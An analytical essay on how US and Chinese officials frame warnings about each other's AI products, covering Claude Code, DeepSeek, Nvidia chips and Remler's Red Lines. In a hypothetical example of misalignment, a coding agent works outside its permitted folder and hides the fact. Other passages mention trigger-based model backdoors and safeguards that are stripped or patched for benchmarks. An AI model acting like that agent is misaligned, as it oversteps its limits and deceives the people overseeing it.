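# How governments use the language of AI safety against foreign products

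## What governments say about foreign AI products

Governments often warn their citizens and companies against technology from rival countries, and many recent warnings concern artificial intelligence. On 8 July 2026, the Chinese government told users to uninstall or update an American AI coding tool. In the same week, two committees of the US House of Representatives were questioning American firms that build on Chinese AI models, according to the journalist Constantin's *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (2026).

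Officials who issue such warnings call the product unsafe, insecure or untrustworthy, sometimes all at once. Some of the warnings describe real faults, some protect home industries, and a good many do both. Five disputes, in the order in which they began, run through the argument about them:

- 2012, Huawei: the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese makers Huawei and ZTE endangered American networks.
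- 2020, TikTok: President Trump ordered ByteDance, the video app's Chinese owner, to sell its American business.
- April 2025, Chinese AI models: the House Select Committee on China called the chatbot from the Chinese developer DeepSeek a tool for spying and stealing.
- July 2025, Nvidia chips: China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker over an alleged backdoor, a hidden way into a product that lets someone bypass its normal controls.
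- July 2026, Claude Code: a platform under China's industry ministry warned of a backdoor in this coding tool from the American company Anthropic.

By November 2026, Nvidia had stopped shipping China the AI chips that the US government had licensed for sale there (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). That month, the two House committees published their findings on Chinese models. The companies they had examined were using the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

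The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee opened that report with Huawei, describing its cheap equipment, an early warning that carriers ignored, and the $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. The comparison is an example of framing, which means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out and others recede. It draws attention to the cost of removing a product once it has spread, and away from the fact that the AI models are open-weight. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them on their own machines, so a company using one need not keep any connection to its maker. The chairmen do name one difference from Huawei, which strengthens their case. A model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower because people can copy it, rename it and build it into other products. Chinese state media gave the same inquiry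 the opposite framing. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) emphasised American motives and the costs to American firms, and quoted Chinese industry experts who saw a political agenda.

### Safety, security and trust

Calling a foreign AI product "unsafe" can mean three different things. A safety claim is that the product may cause harm by how it behaves, for example by giving dangerous help or acting against its user's wishes. A security claim is that a hostile party could use it to spy, sabotage or manipulate. A trust claim is that it is suspect because of who makes it or which state can give its maker orders. English-speaking officials blur these claims out of habit. Chinese officials have a further reason to do so, since one Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security.

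Williams, in *Beyond Huawei and TikTok*, similarly sorted American worries about Chinese technology companies into risks that lie in the technology and risks that come from China's system of government. A single statement can include both. When the investigation of American firms began in April 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said that the Chinese models carried hidden vulnerabilities, which is a security claim. According to the committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), he added that a censorship regime had trained the models, and that their makers answer to Chinese law and could hand over data on request. The point about Chinese law is a trust claim, and it would stand even if testers found no vulnerabilities.

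Safety, security and trust claims need different evidence. Testers can check a safety claim by watching what the product does, and a security claim by finding how an attacker could get in. Testing can't settle a trust claim, because even if the code is clean now, the maker could obey a government order to change it in a later update. The evidence has to come from laws, ownership and what the state has demanded before. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee used this kind of evidence in a letter to the rental company Airbnb, relying on a Chinese legal duty to “support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work”. American law can give Chinese buyers the same kind of worry. In May 2025 two members of Congress introduced a bill to require advanced chips to include security mechanisms that would detect smuggling, and Chinese regulators cited calls of this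 kind when they summoned Nvidia.

### Six alleged dangers

In these claims, officials allege six kinds of danger. It helps to distinguish them because evidence for one is often wrongly presented as evidence for another.

The most familiar claim is about data collection. China's National Vulnerability Database, a platform affiliated with the industry ministry, stated that Claude Code could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic without consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. A tester can check this by recording the traffic leaving the computer, reading what it contains and comparing it with what the user agreed to. Officials called it a backdoor, though code that sends data out is not quite the same as code that lets someone in. The House chairmen told Airbnb that customers' prompts could end up on outside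 systems, according to Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*. That can happen if a firm uses a model over the internet on someone else's servers, but it does not follow if the firm downloads the model and runs it on its own.

Remote control or shutdown means that someone outside can direct the product or switch it off. China's internet regulator raised this concern about Nvidia's H20 chip, citing unnamed American experts who considered the technology for tracking and disabling chips mature (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. Good evidence would be finding the mechanism in the chip or its software, or a demonstration in which an outsider stops a working chip. Evidence that engineers could build such a mechanism is much weaker, because it doesn't show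 whether this chip has one.

The allegation of content control is that a state shapes what a product tells people. In the Airbnb letter, the chairmen accused Chinese models of covertly censoring and manipulating information in line with Chinese law. Testers can check for slanted answers by asking models from different countries the same politically sensitive questions in several languages. Testing the maker's own app and a downloaded copy of the model separately helps, because a filter in the app does not carry over to the downloaded copy, but a slant from training does. Showing that a state is behind even a clear slant also requires evidence of a rule or order. China has published rules for AI models, and the chairmen cited its 2023 measures on generative AI.

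Another complaint is weak safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse, for example, to help build a weapon. In their letter to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, the chairmen argued that Chinese developers copy American models through distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, and that the copies keep the abilities but lose the safeguards. One way to test this is to send the same harmful requests to both models and count the refusals. However, anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, wherever it was made, and the House committees put the cost for one Chinese model at a few thousand dollars. For a fair comparison, a Chinese open-weight model should therefore be tested against an American open-weight model, and not only against an American one that users can reach solely through its maker's servers.

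A warning about dangerous capability concerns what a model can do when it complies. The House committees cite the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer reported in September 2026 that this model could build complete cyberattack programs on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model whose release had been judged too dangerous five months earlier. Testers can show this capability by giving the model flawed software in a sealed environment and counting the working attacks. The committees also pointed to breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions that autumn, in which, by public accounts, the attacker used a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model. The breaches show that criminals use such models, but not that the same attacker would have failed with an American or European one. The Zhipu comparison is also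 awkward for the committees, because both countries have built the capability, and the difference is that Zhipu released its model's weights.

The last danger is misalignment, in which a model acts on its own in pursuit of aims its developers and users did not intend. For example, a coding agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software) might be told to stay inside one folder, but work outside it because the job is easier there, and hide the fact. Evidence would have to come from many runs in which nobody had asked for the misconduct. Testers would also have to rule out that the maker had deliberately trained the model to do it, since that would be sabotage, which falls under security. Misalignment is the danger most particular to AI, yet it plays little part in official warnings about foreign products. None of the five headline findings of the House report names it. The closest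 is a finding that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

### Who speaks, and how the voices add up

The claims that outsiders can check tend to come from regulators. For example, the Chinese vulnerability database listed the affected releases of Claude Code by number, so any user could check the claim. But regulators often serve ministries with other tasks, and the ministry behind this database is also responsible for developing Chinese industry.

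Intelligence and security agencies base what they say partly on material the public cannot see. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the federal cyber-defence agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Most of their notice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), reads as a security bulletin with technical advice for the targets of the copying. The agencies also wrote that the copying threatened “U.S. technological leadership”, which is an economic and strategic interest.

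Trade ministries can turn a warning into a binding rule. The US Commerce Department keeps the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it, and houses the government's AI-testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2025 the chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on China pressed the department to direct that body, then named the AI Safety Institute, towards the threat from China (*House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role*, 2025). The department both tests Chinese models and restricts Chinese firms, and the legislators who urge it to do so then cite the tests.

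Legislators can write to companies, demand documents and publish statements without a technical finding. They sometimes concede points that a regulator would leave out. For example, the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) records a letter in which the chairmen recognised that American firms may choose Chinese models for their competitive abilities and lower cost.

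State broadcasters and newspapers, and social media accounts tied to them, carry the message to people who never read official notices. American officials more often use their own social media accounts. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used X to accuse the Chinese company Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* described the accusation as part of a coordinated signal from several officials.

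Regulators and state media can reinforce one another, as they did in China over Nvidia's H20 chip. On 31 July 2025 the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia, and the state news agency, Xinhua, distributed the regulator's statement the same day (*China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025). In August the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, demanded “convincing security proofs” from Nvidia. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV then told readers they were free not to buy a chip that was neither green, nor advanced, nor safe (The Standard, *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*). By 12 August the authorities had quietly advised firms against the chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September the regulator told companies to cancel orders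 for a different Nvidia chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

The steps overlapped, and nothing in them proves a single plan, but they can reinforce each other without anyone producing new evidence about the chip. A notice gives commentators something official to cite. They spread it and add complaints, in this case about the chip's age and energy use. An instruction not to buy then makes avoiding the chip the safe choice for purchasing managers, and outsiders may take the instruction as a sign that the notice was right.

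American documents can also draw on one another. The chairmen's letter to Airbnb cited the Select Committee's own 2025 report on DeepSeek and a federal test of DeepSeek's models, and the November report drew on the agencies' September advisory. Some of the material comes from other sources, such as a security study by the researchers Paul Kassianik and Amin Karbasi that the letter also cited. But counting the documents would still overstate the number of separate findings.

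Governments may have to rely on publicity instead of a ban to deal with open-weight models. A Brookings Institution scholar named Chan told CNBC that it is "ultimately impossible" to ban them because the weights are freely available online, as quoted in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* (2026). The coverage also raised the option of telling American companies about the models' risks and weaknesses.

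### Why "strategic" does not mean "false"

A government uses a warning strategically when it issues or times the warning for the advantage it brings. Its motive does not determine whether the product has the fault. The Chinese notice about Claude Code suited a government in a technology contest with the United States, but Anthropic had confirmed the week before that it had hidden code in the tool to track users' locations, according to Chow (2026), in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*.

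Officials concerned only with security also have to decide when to issue a warning. Publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers, so it can be right to wait; the Claude Code notice directed users to a newer version without the code. An agency may also need time to remove details that would expose its sources. Buyers pay most attention to a warning when they are about to buy. The Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia about two weeks after the US government lifted its block on H20 sales. That timing looks like bargaining, but an official sincerely worried about the chips would also have wanted an answer before firms installed hundreds of thousands more of them.

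The timing of a warning does little by itself to show whether an official is honest or cynical. It can be more revealing if the official knew of the danger earlier and withheld it until a negotiation. Users stayed exposed in the meantime, so it is fair to ask how serious the official thought the danger was. Selective disclosure is harder to spot. Suppose a foreign coding tool and a domestic one both send location data to their makers, and the government publishes only the foreign case. The notice is accurate, but readers come away believing that the domestic tool is safer. Only a test of the domestic tool would correct them, and the office that wrote the notice may have little reason to run one.

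## The first view: control by a rival state is itself the danger

Some officials and analysts believe a foreign product can be too dangerous to use even if nobody has found a fault in it, because its software keeps changing after the sale. Routers, phone apps and coding tools receive updates from their makers, often automatically, so the code that inspectors approved may be replaced within weeks. If a rival government can order the maker to send out a harmful update, a clean inspection protects the buyer only until the next update.

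People who hold this view ask whether a rival state can give the supplier orders, and what customers would lose if the supplier obeyed one in a crisis. The supplier could spy on customers, sabotage the product, or withdraw it along with its updates and repairs. The danger is latent control, meaning power over a product that a state holds even if it has never used that power.

The US Commerce Department reasoned this way about the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in June 2024. Daniel Remler, a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recounts the decision in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Russian law compels companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, and antivirus software has privileged access to the computers it protects. The department found that combination an unacceptable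 risk however well the software performed, and it banned the company's products. American judges accepted a similar preventive argument about TikTok's Chinese ownership in 2025. People who hold this view are also not reassured by the years British inspectors spent reviewing Huawei's code, because inspectors can't check updates that haven't been written yet.

The argument is strongest for AI models that customers use over the internet. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, points out that these customers have no technical means of checking that the model answering is the one advertised, or that the maker has not altered the answers on its own servers. The maker can do this without sending out an update. The argument is weaker for an open-weight model running on the customer's own machines, because nobody in Beijing can alter the downloaded file.

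People who hold this view have two replies. The first is that a model file can contain a dormant fault. Remler notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has documented techniques for making a model produce malicious output only when a specific trigger appears, and testers who don't know the trigger could easily miss it. As with Nvidia's chips, this doesn't show that any particular model contains such a trigger, but it does make a clean test weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

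The other reply is that a company that has built its products around one Chinese model will probably want the next version, which may come with different terms. Moonshot's licence for its Kimi K3 model already requires firms that sell access to models, and earn more than $20 million a year, to sign a separate agreement before using it commercially. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee add that, according to reports, Beijing has weighed limits on foreigners' use of China's strongest models. “What begins as cheap to adopt can become costly to depend on”, they write. They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports combined with “high-stickiness ecosystem binding”. Many software companies with no state behind them also use low prices to make customers dependent. And a firm that Moonshot cut off would still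 have the copy it had downloaded, so it would fall behind gradually, whereas a phone network fails at once if its equipment stops working.

### What Chinese law requires

The usual legal premise is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 10 allows the intelligence agencies to work abroad as well as at home. Article 14 lets them ask organisations and citizens for the help they need, and Article 28 provides for up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases, for people who obstruct them. Because of the secrecy duty, a company that had received a request could not lawfully warn its customers.

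Lawyers disagree about how far these articles reach. In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that Chinese law does not empower the authorities to make manufacturers plant backdoors. Defenders of this reading point to the words “in accordance with the law” and to Article 8, under which intelligence work must respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, answered in 2019 that a narrow reading gives foreigners little comfort, because a company that insisted on it would have no independent court to turn to. Jeremy Daum, who translates Chinese legislation at Yale, has argued that the law matters less than its critics suppose, because the authorities could pressure companies before 2017 and could still do so without it.

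Like Clarke and Daum, Remler focuses on the political system more than the statute. He quotes the duty to assist, but argues more broadly that in China “any company can function as an instrument of state power”, and that none has the legal basis or the political room to refuse the party. He also describes a 2021 rule that requires Chinese entities to report security flaws to the government before disclosing them publicly. Even when a product's maker behaves honestly, state agencies may therefore know about a weakness while foreign customers are still exposed to it.

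This is good evidence that the Chinese state could use a company against its foreign customers, but weaker evidence that it would. Getting caught even once would damage the sales of all Chinese exporters, which gives the state a strong reason for restraint in peacetime. In a war over Taiwan, for example, those sales might already be lost, so that reason might no longer apply. This is why people who hold this view talk so much about crises.

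### When is replacement worth the cost?

In practice, the argument amounts to a rule of expected loss, which is to replace the product when p × L > C. Here p is the probability that the rival state uses its control while the product is in service, L is the loss if it does, and C is the cost of replacing the product.

Suppose an electricity company runs its grid on control software from a rival country. The numbers here are invented. There is a 10% chance of a serious crisis between the two countries during the ten years the software will be in use, and a 30% chance that in such a crisis the rival would order the maker to disable it. The chance of a shutdown order, p, is then 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%. If a shutdown would cost $2 billion, the expected loss is $60 million. Replacing the software costs $40 million, so the company should replace it.

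| Case | p | L | p × L | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid software, first estimate | 3% | $2 billion | $60 million | $40 million | Replace |
| After a clean inspection | 2.5% | $2 billion | $50 million | $40 million | Replace |
| If a crisis is half as likely | 1.5% | $2 billion | $30 million | $40 million | Keep |
| Half as likely, but before installation | 1.5% | $2 billion | $30 million | $5 million | Buy elsewhere |
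| Chatbot in a furniture shop | 3% | $1 million | $30,000 | $200,000 | Keep |

A clean inspection hardly changes the result, because it rules out harmful code that is already there, while most of p concerns an order that may come later. This is the main point of people who hold this view. But the decision flips when the chance of a crisis falls from 10% to 5%, and nobody can measure that chance to within five points. An honest official could therefore put p above or below its break-even value, which is C divided by L, or 2% here.

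Timing affects this calculation more than inspection does. Before installation, the only cost of avoiding the product is the higher price of an alternative, so even a small risk justifies buying elsewhere. Once the product has spread, C also includes the cost of removing it. The House chairmen's best evidence is about products that had already spread. Besides Huawei, they describe the Chinese drone maker DJI. Police departments, farmers and power companies were all using its cheap drones by the time the federal government restricted new foreign models in December 2025. Chinese AI models may be spreading faster. A CNAS (2026) article published in April put their share of global AI workloads at 1% in late 2024 and 30% a year later.

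The rule also explains why a government may want to remove a product that each of its buyers is right to keep. If a thousand small firms use the same foreign software, a single order could hit all of them on the same day, when none can borrow capacity from another. Their joint loss would then be larger than the sum of their separate losses, and no single buyer has a reason to count the difference. That difference can justify removing the product. The number of firms alone does not, because replacement costs add up along with the losses.

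The rule is easy to abuse by setting L, the size of the loss, very high. An official who describes the loss as defeat in a war can justify replacing almost any product, at almost any probability of defeat. So anyone who uses the argument should explain how the product would contribute to that loss, and how much of the damage would happen without it.

### The American case in *Red Lines*

Remler's *Red Lines* (June 2026) is the fullest recent American statement of this view as applied to AI. He argues that Chinese models threaten the United States both when the Chinese state uses them directly and when they spread abroad, and that the spread gives Beijing leverage “even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger”. He accepts that some of the risks come with any capable AI system that lacks safeguards, but he attributes the most significant ones to the political system that builds the models.

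His military evidence is fairly modest. Procurement records show the Chinese armed forces adopting models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, with at least some units using them for intelligence work. He judges such models good enough for selective use in analysis and planning, but not ready for the battlefield because of power supply, delay and jamming. He regards these as engineering problems that will be solved in time. The military argument also has little to do with whether an American firm should use a Chinese chatbot, since the Chinese army will have the model either way.

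Remler expects cyberattacks to have the most immediate effect. On CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, the Chinese models he examined could handle routine security testing but needed human guidance for complex attacks with several steps, while OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete some tasks as well as a mid-level human operator. He thought Chinese models might reach that level during 2026. By September the Zhipu model that the House committees cite was building complete attack programs on its own. On cyberattacks, Remler objects that nobody controls such a model once attackers have downloaded it, rather than that a rival state does. An American company can close the account of a hacker who uses its servers, but no one can cut off a hacker who runs a Chinese model at home.

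Remler cites two kinds of evidence on biological weapons. The first is that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on the text questions of a test of practical virology, against a human average of 22.6%. The second is that several Chinese developers' safeguards weakened sharply when they moved to models that reason at length before answering. On one set of harmful biology questions, the refusal rate fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's Hunyuan models and from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao models. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks had exposed the problem, which suggests to Remler that the developers patch safeguards to match published scores. He concedes that it is unclear how any of this translates into a real risk of misuse. These are claims about safety, and they would be just as serious if the developers were not from a rival state.

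虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of *Red Lines* on a business news site, includes a summary that puts Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind American ones. Remler's own figures vary by task. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult software repairs, the best Chinese models scored about 50% and the leading American ones more than 55%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents working through a computer's command line, Zhipu's GLM-5 scored 56.2%, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 54% but behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 65%. He also quotes Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie, who said early in 2026 that the gap might be widening.

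Remler thinks officials pay too much attention to this gap, because a model that can run a cyber campaign is dangerous even if an American model would run it better. Remler also argues that basing policy on the rankings makes people complacent when the lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. This seems right to the extent that the danger lies in what a model can do. It is less clearly right for decisions about restricting Chinese models, because a hacker who can get an equally capable model elsewhere loses little when one is restricted.

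His first recommendation is that the Commerce Department publish a national security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. By June 2026 the department had published only three assessments, all weeks or months late. Remler writes in Just Security that he saw CAISI, the department's testing body, examine DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then went unpublished for months while the department's leaders hesitated. American and British testers have since assessed Kimi K3 together and published within days, so quick publication is possible.

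Remler's proposal is slightly odd for someone who thinks state control is the main danger. Three days is enough to count refusals and successful hijackings, but hardly enough to search for a hidden trigger, and no test can reveal what Beijing will order next year. Remler argues that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. He also proposes testing standards under which any model that passed, American or foreign, "would be considered safe". Someone who strictly held the first view couldn't accept that, because Kaspersky's software would have stayed on sale if it had been judged on performance.

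Remler also hopes that joint testing with allies would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss restrictions as protectionism. But on 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, an official at China's internet regulator, accused unnamed countries of fabricating test reports on AI models to smear other countries' technology, according to 太原新闻网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026).

### Beijing argues the same way

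On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on AI risks in the journal of the internet regulator. In its opening sentence, which 财新网's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reprinted, he calls AI the main battlefield of global technological competition. He then sets out six risks, in an order that 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) preserves:

1. Political security: hostile forces use generative AI to produce rumours and harmful content cheaply and in bulk.
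2. Cyberattack and defence: AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws and the writing of malicious code.
3. Espionage and leaks: foreign spies use AI to gather data, and Chinese users feed sensitive information into foreign AI products.
4. Technological monopoly: certain countries invoke national security to justify blacklists, export controls and closed systems.
5. Social governance: opaque algorithms and poisoned data can amplify prejudice, and nobody knows who answers for an automated decision.
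6. Warfare: AI is moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, as Chen says the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran has shown.

Under the second risk, Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. As Martin (2026) observes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, Chen doesn't allege that anyone has used either model against China, and he gives no example of an attack. He argues that some countries and organisations now have the ability to carry out one, and that this ability endangers China's critical infrastructure. Remler reasons about Chinese models in much the same way. Western governments share Chen's concern to a degree. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned in June that advanced models could reshape cyber operations within months, though Martin notes that reports of software flaws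 have since reached record levels without a proportionate rise in attacks. Martin also notes that Chen left out China's own offensive cyber operations.

The decision rule doesn't help China much with the second risk, because it is for deciding whether to remove a product, and China can't remove a model that someone abroad might use to attack it. The rule fits the third risk better. A Chinese official who types state business into a foreign chatbot gives it to a company that another government can compel. The House chairmen have the same fear about Airbnb's customers, except that the government they worry about is China's.

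Beijing can use American writing to support this view. Remler explains that American firms could detect and disrupt several Chinese influence operations because the operators were using American models, which the makers can monitor and shut down. He counts this in those models' favour, but to a Chinese security official it is an admission that the makers watch foreign users and can cut them off. The Chinese editors who introduce the translation on 虎嗅网 argue more generally that the worldwide use of American products lets Washington turn them into weapons. They cite the limits on Russia's access to American software after the war in Ukraine began.

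Chen's position is in tension with his own government's. 新华网's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) reports that in July Xi Jinping called on countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI and to stop placing their own security above that of others. Chen repeats this complaint in his fourth risk, but in his third he treats Chinese citizens' use of foreign software as a matter of national security. American officials are no more consistent when they dismiss Chinese warnings about Nvidia and Anthropic as mere politics.

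### Does the argument condemn every foreign supplier?

Every state can put some pressure on the companies within its borders. Under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, for example, the American government can order communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. If the possibility of a government order were enough to make a foreign product too dangerous to use, France should avoid American software and the United States should avoid Dutch machinery. This reasoning is probably wrong, because it would rule out nearly all trade in technology.

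Those who hold this view reply that they rank states by hostility and products by how critical they are. The US Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on internet-connected cars, which Remler offers as a model for AI, covers suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction but not allied ones. He also argues that American orders differ from Chinese ones because a company can't appeal a Chinese demand for data to an independent court. He accepts that the danger of Chinese AI varies by use, and that defence systems and power grids deserve more caution than ordinary commercial uses.

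The reply improves the rule. A buyer who drops one supplier must choose another, which also carries risk, so switching removes only the difference between the two risks. If p′ is the risk from the replacement, the rule becomes (p − p′) × L > C. Suppose the electricity company moves to an ally's software with p′ at 0.5%. The benefit is 2.5% of $2 billion, or $50 million, which still exceeds the $40 million cost. If the ally is less dependable and p′ is 1.5%, the benefit falls to $30 million and the company should keep its current supplier. The rule still allows trade with friends because the difference in risk between one friendly supplier and another is usually too small to justify the cost of switching.

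One remaining problem is that relations between countries can change faster than infrastructure can be replaced, so a grid operator buying for the next ten years has to guess which countries will still be friendly by then. Another is that the line between critical and ordinary products is hard to hold. Remler himself calls it unstable, since code that a start-up writes today may later end up with a defence contractor. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, went further and said that Airbnb's and Anysphere's use of Chinese models threatens “critical infrastructure Americans use every day”. If a holiday-rental company counts as critical infrastructure, ranking products by criticality no longer limits the argument. Holders of this view who want to keep the limit would have to name in advance some uses of Chinese AI that they would not restrict.

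The rule can also count in favor of a Chinese product, which its American supporters would not welcome. A European manufacturer might have to choose between an American model that it reaches over the internet and a Chinese one that it can download. The American government is the friendlier of the two, but it could order the American company to end the service, while neither government could switch off the downloaded copy. The Chinese model may well be easier to hijack, and it may slant its answers on Taiwan, but the manufacturer would be at less risk of losing it in a crisis.

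## The second view: the warnings are trade and containment policy

People who hold the second view think many warnings about foreign AI are really trade policy, which aims to win sales for domestic firms, or containment, which aims to hold back a rival state's technology. A government that wants its own companies to sell more AI and a rival's to sell less could put a tariff on the rival's products, but the purpose would be obvious. It could subsidise its own companies, but it would have to find the money. It could also have an agency announce that the rival's products are dangerous, and on this view governments often choose that option.

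Safety warnings suit both trade and containment aims because they are easy to issue and hard to refute. Nobody can prove that a product contains no hidden trigger and will never receive a harmful update, and the government can keep its own evidence secret. Judges also tend to defer to governments on security, and world trade rules excuse security measures that would otherwise break them. An official who argued only that domestic firms deserved the market would get neither legal benefit.

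Some officials openly state a commercial aim alongside the security one. In July 2026 Tom Cotton (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Chinese open-weight models might contain backdoors and that audits gave only limited assurance. He proposed a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models, which he said would also send “an unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives”. He wanted export controls to limit China's ability to serve customers around the world. He also wanted foreign customers to build on American models so that the United States could set “standards, norms, and dependencies”, though the House chairmen call it a threat when China pursues such dependencies.

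### How a warning moves a sale

A warning works by raising the buyer's estimate of risk. In an invented example, an insurance company can run a foreign model for $200,000 a year or a domestic one for $300,000. It thinks a breach costing $10 million has a 1% chance each year with either model, so it picks the cheaper one. Then a government agency warns about the foreign model, and the company raises its estimate for that model to 2%. The extra expected loss is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a year, which cancels the price advantage just as a 50% tariff would.

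A procurement officer often makes the decision and has reasons to be even more cautious. If the officer ignores the warning and a breach follows, investigators will find the warning in the file, but probably nobody will notice an unnecessary $100,000 expense. Banning contractors from using the product spreads the effect further, since a firm with one federal contract may find it simpler to drop the product everywhere than to keep two sets of tools.

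The domestic supplier gains the sale and some freedom to raise its price. If the insurance company comes to believe the risk is 3%, the supplier could charge up to $400,000 before the foreign model looked cheaper again, although competition among domestic suppliers would hold the price down.

All of this happens whether or not the warning is true. If the real risk is 3%, the agency has corrected the company's mistake, and the company is right to pay more. If it is 1%, the agency has in effect taxed the company, and a domestic supplier benefits. So the fact that a warning shifted sales doesn't show that anyone issued it for that purpose.

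### Beijing's standing answer

The Chinese government answers many foreign restrictions with nearly the same sentence. In February 2025, after some South Korean government departments blocked DeepSeek, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China “always opposes” overstretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology (China Daily, 2025). Six weeks later, his colleague Mao Ning gave much the same response to reports that bureaus of the US Commerce Department had banned DeepSeek from government devices, according to *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues* (Zhou, 2025).

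When Xi Jinping complained about American security policy in Shanghai in July 2026, he also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, and 29 countries had just signed an agreement with China to set up a new AI cooperation organisation (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). The complaint therefore helps China present itself as the more open supplier, which gives it a commercial and diplomatic advantage of its own.

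The formula doesn't distinguish between kinds of restriction. A department that blocks a chatbot on its own computers barely reduces the developer's sales, and a cautious employer might do the same with any new online service. Guo also said that Beijing had never asked companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally. That denial doesn't cover the case that worries foreigners most, a request under China's National Intelligence Law, which would be legal in China.

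China's Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller answer in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), after American officials threatened sanctions over distillation. The spokesperson called the threats “a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere” and argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones to have been copied from them, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and that nearly 200 American startups opposed cutting off access. The timing is relevant to whether copying happened, but it is weak evidence because a company can collect a model's answers and train on them within weeks. The startups' opposition shows that a ban would hurt some Americans, but it isn't evidence about whether the Chinese company Moonshot copied anyone.

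Distillation is probably Beijing's best example. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) criticizes Anthropic for turning this into a national security matter and argues that Washington wants to keep the “competitive order aligned with America's own interests”. Much of Anthropic's complaint is indeed the kind a supplier makes about a customer who broke the terms of service. The security part rests on a claim the House chairmen also made to Anysphere, that the copied models lose the original's safeguards.

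### Western critics of their own governments

Western critics raise different objections. *Banning TikTok*, a 2023 paper from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, accepted that foreign ownership raises real security issues. But it argued that the TikTok debate also included market access issues “more associated with trade than national security”, and it criticised the two leading bills for ignoring harms that American apps also cause, such as loss of privacy and addictive design. It also raised the idea of reciprocity, under which the United States could restrict Chinese apps until China, which largely bans American social media, opened its market. That would be an ordinary trade dispute with a known way to end it, and the restrictions would not depend on calling the app a danger.

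Modern Diplomacy's *The Securitization of Everything* (2026) describes how Washington restricted exports of chip-design software to China on security grounds in May 2025. China responded with limits on rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need, and by late June Washington had lifted the restriction in exchange for faster rare-earth shipments. The article also cites France's refusal to let the Canadian company Couche-Tard buy the supermarket chain Carrefour. It accepts that some of the threats are real but warns that governments could lose the ability to tell “protecting citizens” from “protecting incumbents”.

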